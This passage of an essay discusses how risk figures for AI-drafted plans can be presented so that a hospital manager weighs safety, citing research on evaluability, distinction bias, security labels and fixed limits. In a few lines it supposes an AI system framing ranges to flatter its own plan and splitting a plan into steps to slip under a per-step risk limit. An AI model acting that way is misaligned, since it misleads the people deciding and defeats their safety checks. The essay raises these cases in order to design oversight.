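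The experimenter therefore has to establish in advance which attribute is primary, perhaps by having the model divide 100 points between the attributes, as Slovic's students did. She could also set the order herself. *LCO* (2026), for example, instructs a model comparing two agents to treat safety as "paramount" and task completion as secondary, but doesn't specify how much more safety should count. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with assigned priorities followed the broad order more reliably than the exact numerical balance.

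Unlike a person, a model doesn't retain its earlier answers when it starts a new conversation, so it can do both tasks many times. The experimenter could then estimate θ for each model, not just for a group.

She would need to swap the order of the plans, because models tend to choose plans in certain positions, and leave a different value blank in some trials, to control for scale compatibility. She should also run the test with and without written reasoning, because a model that first works out a price for each percentage point of risk could use the same price in both tasks, which would bring θ close to 1.

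## How can plans be presented so that risk and safety count?

The hospital manager's AI system could show her the same five plans in many ways, some of which would make her more likely to consider the chance of failure. Some make that chance easier to judge, which helps with low evaluability. To counter the prominence effect, she also has to work out what she would give up for more safety.

### Ranges and familiar risks

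The cheapest help with evaluability is a sentence about what is normal, which was enough to remove the preference reversal for Hsee's CD players. For a probability, the range has to come from similar projects, because on a scale from 0% to 100% every small risk looks excellent. Suppose the failure rates of comparable projects run from 0.2% to 4%. On the sloping evaluation function, the gap between 0.5% and 2% is then

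1.5 ÷ (4 − 0.2) ≈ 0.39

compared with 0.015 on the full scale, so it should seem about 26 times as large.

Giving a range may not help people weigh the date when harm would appear. In Ebert and Prelec's experiments, a range made almost no difference to how participants valued a delayed prize, but a row of slashes whose length represented the delay made people more sensitive to time. The system could therefore draw each delay as a bar, although those experiments didn't test delayed harm.

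Comparing a plan with a familiar risk can also help, but the chemical-plant scenarios suggest that people need a lot of context first. "About as likely as a failed payroll update" would mean something to a manager who has experienced one and knows how often they happen. The comparison could still mislead her if the two risks differ in other ways. People react far more strongly to nuclear waste than to equally dangerous radon, and she might similarly accept or refuse the plan because of how she feels about payroll.

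### Plans side by side

Putting plans next to each other lets the manager see which is safest without knowing what is normal. The main objection is distinction bias, which can make a difference seem more important than it later turns out to be. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some predicted how happy they would be with each of four sales figures, while the others considered only one figure. The table shows average happiness on a scale from 1 to 9.

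| Copies sold | All four figures seen | One figure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures expected 240 sales to make them much happier than 80. Among students who saw only one figure, the difference between 80 and 240 was small enough to be due to chance, and their expected happiness depended on whether anyone had bought the book at all.

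The same mistake can lead to bad choices. In another experiment, some students at a Chinese university chose between recalling a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. But among students who were assigned one of these combinations, those who recalled a success were much happier (2.41 compared with −0.71, on a scale from −4 to 4), and the size of the chocolate made no clear difference to how much they enjoyed it.

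Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in 2021 (*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*). The book result replicated, but the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed.

This objection has a good reply in the case of safety. Hsee and Zhang advise against direct comparison when the aim is to enjoy the result and people will experience only one option. They recommend it when the aim is something else, such as admitting the students with the most academic potential. The manager also has a different aim, which is to protect patients. Plans with a 2% chance of failure will fail four times as often as plans with a 0.5% chance, whether or not any manager feels the difference.

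The objection is stronger for the other attributes. A plan that takes 10 weeks looks clearly better than one that takes 11, but a year later hardly anyone may remember the extra week. If the comparison makes that week seem important, the manager might accept a higher risk to save it. She could guard against this by considering each timetable alone and writing down what it would mean for her staff. Hsee and Zhang suggest something similar for people shopping for speakers, which is to listen to each pair in a separate room.

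### Categories for hospitals and gadgets

Attaching a category to a figure, such as "good" or a letter grade, also makes it easier to judge. Hsee and Zhang repeated the book study, replacing sales with a professor's grade for the poems, from A to D. This time students gave almost identical answers whether they saw one grade or all four, presumably because they already knew what each grade meant.

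In *Strategies for Reporting Health Plan Performance Information to Consumers*, Hibbard, Slovic and colleagues (2002) also found that people gave quality more weight when choosing health plans if the format made it easier to evaluate. They assigned their 162 participants to the formats at random, so pre-existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

Peters and colleagues (2009), in *Bringing meaning to numbers*, added boundary lines and evaluative labels to graphs of the quality of care. In four experiments, these additions led people to make more use of the quality figures. They also led people who were less good with numbers to rely less on their current mood, which had nothing to do with the care. The experiments involved 811 people, 207 of them aged 65 or over, so the effect isn't limited to students (Science Codex, *Finding quality health care*).

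The labels in these experiments appeared alongside the figures, which matters because a category alone works like a cut-off and hides the differences between plans on the same side of it.

Security labels for internet-connected devices are closer to the manager's problem, because they describe a risk. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020), about 2,900 British adults each made 20 imaginary purchases, choosing one of three devices or none each time. The devices differed in price and functions, and some carried a security label. Each person saw only one version of the label. The table shows how much each version multiplied the odds of picking a device, averaged over cameras, televisions, thermostats and wearables, and how likely people thought it was that a device with that label could be hacked.

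| Label | Odds compared with no label | Chance it can be hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Good features listed, with a security icon | 5.46 | 49% |
| Good features listed | 5.21 | 51% |
| Grade A | 3.56 | 43% |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 | 44% |
| Grade D | 2.22 | 58% |
| Bad features listed | 2.09 | 55% |
| Grade G | 0.84 | 63% |

Premium functions multiplied the odds by about 12, so security still mattered less than what the device could do. But except on televisions, people would pay about as much for either label that listed good features as for premium functions.

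Disclosing risks on a label can make people more likely to choose a risky product. The label that listed bad features doubled the odds that people would pick the device, even though it disclosed that the device shared personal information with other companies and would soon stop getting security support. Low evaluability could explain this, because people in that group never saw a better label and an end date for support is hard to judge alone, whereas a G is plainly at the bottom of a scale from A to G. They may also have assumed that a device with no label was even worse.

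A study with stronger incentives found the opposite for risky labels. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, offered people discount coupons for a $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. In each row of a list, a person might choose between a $35 coupon for a device without security updates and a smaller coupon for one with automatic updates. The researchers said they would carry out one row at random, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. (The device did not exist, and everyone received $10 instead.)

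People were willing to pay more for a device with no security information than for one whose label disclosed risky practices, because they assumed the unlabelled device was similar to others on the market. A missing risk figure could therefore make a plan look better or worse, depending on what the reader assumes, so it is safest to give the figure for every plan.

Emami-Naeini and colleagues also found that people misread some labels. "No access control" meant that the owner couldn't control who used the device, but about 60% of people misunderstood it, and nearly all of these thought the manufacturer had no control over the device. People who understood both of the terms they were comparing would pay about $4 more for the improvement than people who understood neither. A term like "reversible" on an AI plan could cause similar confusion unless the plan explains what the hospital could restore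 and how long that would take.

More detail doesn't necessarily help. *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 500 people, who at first expected labels with more information to help them more but moved towards simpler ones after comparing products. A manager who asks for every figure may likewise be better served by fewer figures.

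### Who draws the boundaries?

Whoever sets the range or the categories can steer the decision. If "low risk" means up to 1%, the manager's 0.5% plan qualifies but her 2% plan does not. If the cutoff is 2.5%, both qualify, and she may choose between them by their deadlines instead. The US health research agency AHRQ (2009) acknowledges that classifying hospitals involves a judgment about how they should perform.

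Hibbard and her colleagues reply that every change in presentation can influence a decision, so designers should use this influence in ways they can defend. Even a bare "0.5%" has an influence, because people give more weight to attributes that are easier to judge. This is a good reason to explain the figures, but it leaves open who should explain them. An AI system that proposes a plan is a poor choice, since it could pick a range that makes the plan look good. The hospital could instead set the categories before it sees any plans, and print the boundaries next to the labels.

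Categories can also be wrong. AHRQ's *Categorizing High and Low Performance in Quality Reports* describes how researchers in Massachusetts checked the accuracy of performance categories before the public saw ratings of doctors' practices. It warns that, in a large sample, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter to patients.

### A clear label on a poor estimate

A label can make people trust a number that is little better than a guess. Johnson and colleagues thought their labels did not create a false sense of security, because even people who saw grade A put the chance of hacking at 43%. But they did not ask the same question about unlabelled devices, so we can't tell how much the label reassured people. They also did not test what happens when a label is wrong.

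Selection makes this worse when an AI system drafts many plans. Suppose it drafts 20, each with a true 2% chance of failure, and each estimate is equally likely to be half or double the true figure. About ten plans will be labelled 1% and about ten 4%. If the manager considers only the plans labelled 1%, each is twice as risky as its label, even though the system has no bias towards low estimates.

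The usual reply is to show how uncertain the estimate is and where it came from. That is more honest, but the insurance study by Schade and colleagues suggests it may not make people more sensitive to risk. The manager might also see two overlapping ranges and wrongly conclude that the plans are equally safe, so giving a best estimate with each range would help.

### Asking for the trade-off first

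None of this removes the prominence effect, which can occur however clear the figures are. The obvious remedy is to ask the manager, before she sees the plans, how many weeks of delay she would accept to reduce the chance of failure from 2% to 0.5%. If she answers six, the 14-week plan is better for her than the 10-week one, because it takes only four weeks longer.

Asking the question is probably not enough. Slovic's students and Persson's Swedish adults had all stated their own trade-offs, and most then favoured the primary attribute anyway. However, they were choosing between options they had made equal, so their earlier answers gave them no reason to prefer either one. The manager's answer can give her a reason, and if she picks the 10-week plan despite it, the system can point out the contradiction and let her decide which answer to revise.

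The system should also ask the manager to state a number rather than make a series of choices. Fischer and colleagues found the prominence effect in choice-based matching, a common decision-analysis method that uses such a series to find a person's trade-off. If the system asks whether she would accept two weeks, then four, then six, her answers may still give the deadline the extra weight that the question was supposed to remove. Matching answers also depend on which value is left blank, so the system could ask once for weeks and once for a probability, and treat a large disagreement between the two answers as a sign that she hasn't made up her mind.

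A trade-off question should give the number of failures prevented, because a relative reduction in risk is hard to evaluate on its own. In "How much delay is a tenfold lower risk worth?", the risk could fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which prevents 900 failures in a million projects, or from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, which prevents 9.

### Fixed safety limits

A hospital could also refuse any plan with more than a 1% chance of serious failure. Safety then counts whatever the manager's primary attribute is, and she can't exceed the limit to meet a deadline. If all five plans share the same high risk, the limit can rule them all out, while comparing them with each other would miss the problem.

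The objection to a limit is that it treats 0.9% and 1.1% as fundamentally different, although they differ by only 2 failures in 1,000 projects. It could exclude a cheap, fast plan at 1.1% in favour of a slow, expensive one at 0.9%. The hospital can reduce this problem by sending plans near the limit to a second reviewer, and by still weighing risk against cost and time for plans below it. Some arbitrariness will remain, but that may be acceptable in exchange for a rule that people can't argue their way around.

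Limits have other weaknesses. A system could satisfy a limit on single steps by dividing a plan into more of them. Five independent steps with a 0.9% chance of failure each have a combined chance of

1 − 0.991⁵ ≈ 4.4%

so the limit has to apply to the whole plan. And if the limit is zero, the hospital may spend huge sums to remove a tiny risk, as many of Persson's participants were willing to do.

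### Scoring each attribute separately

The manager could instead score every plan on each attribute and combine the scores using weights she set beforehand. She then can't ignore safety just because another attribute seems decisive. An overall rating of each plan wouldn't prevent this, because the prominence effect also appears in ratings.

It might help to have the risk scored by a colleague who doesn't know the deadline and so has no reason to favor the fast plan. A manager who wants that plan could play down its risk, much as Slovic's typist played down the neat candidate's slowness.

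The weights can go wrong if the scores depend on which plans happen to be on the list. Suppose the riskiest plan scores 0 and the safest scores 1, and the manager gives safety a weight of 40. If the plans run from 0.5% to 2%, the gap between those two figures is worth 40 points. If the system adds a plan with a 10% chance of failure, the same gap is worth only

40 × 1.5 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 6 points

unless she raises the weight. She should therefore fix the ends of the scale first, and then decide how much a move from one end to the other is worth.

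### From hospital reports to AI plans

Yan's permission-policy experiment is the closest of these studies to a test on AI. Its "never" rules resemble fixed limits, but they applied to kinds of action rather than to the probability that a plan would fail. People who set rules also approved more overreach when an "ask" rule sent an action back to them. This suggests that a limit protects people only if it allows no exceptions under pressure.

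The case for the other remedies is extrapolated from other fields. Ranges and categories have the best evidence, because in experiments changing the display changed people's decisions. Side-by-side comparison also has good support, though it doesn't always make people favour the more important attribute. The case for trade-off questions, safety limits and separate scoring is based mostly on theories of why the prominence effect occurs.

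### What the manager could see

Here is how the system might present the risk of one invented plan.

> **Plan B: 14 weeks**
>
> **Chance of lost or mixed-up patient records:** about 0.5%, or 1 in 200
>
> **Comparable projects:** typically 1%, from 0.2% (best) to 4% (worst)
>
> **Uncertainty:** 3 failures in 600 similar moves, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%
>
> **Compared with Plan A:** 4 weeks slower, with about 15 fewer failures in every 1,000 such projects

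The reference point and range show that 0.5% is good but not exceptional. The uncertainty shows that Plan B could still be riskier than a typical project, which a "low risk" label would hide. Even the upper figure of 1.5% holds only if the 600 earlier moves were similar to this one, so someone other than the AI system should check that they were. The manager can then decide whether 15 fewer failures in 1,000 projects are worth a four-week delay.
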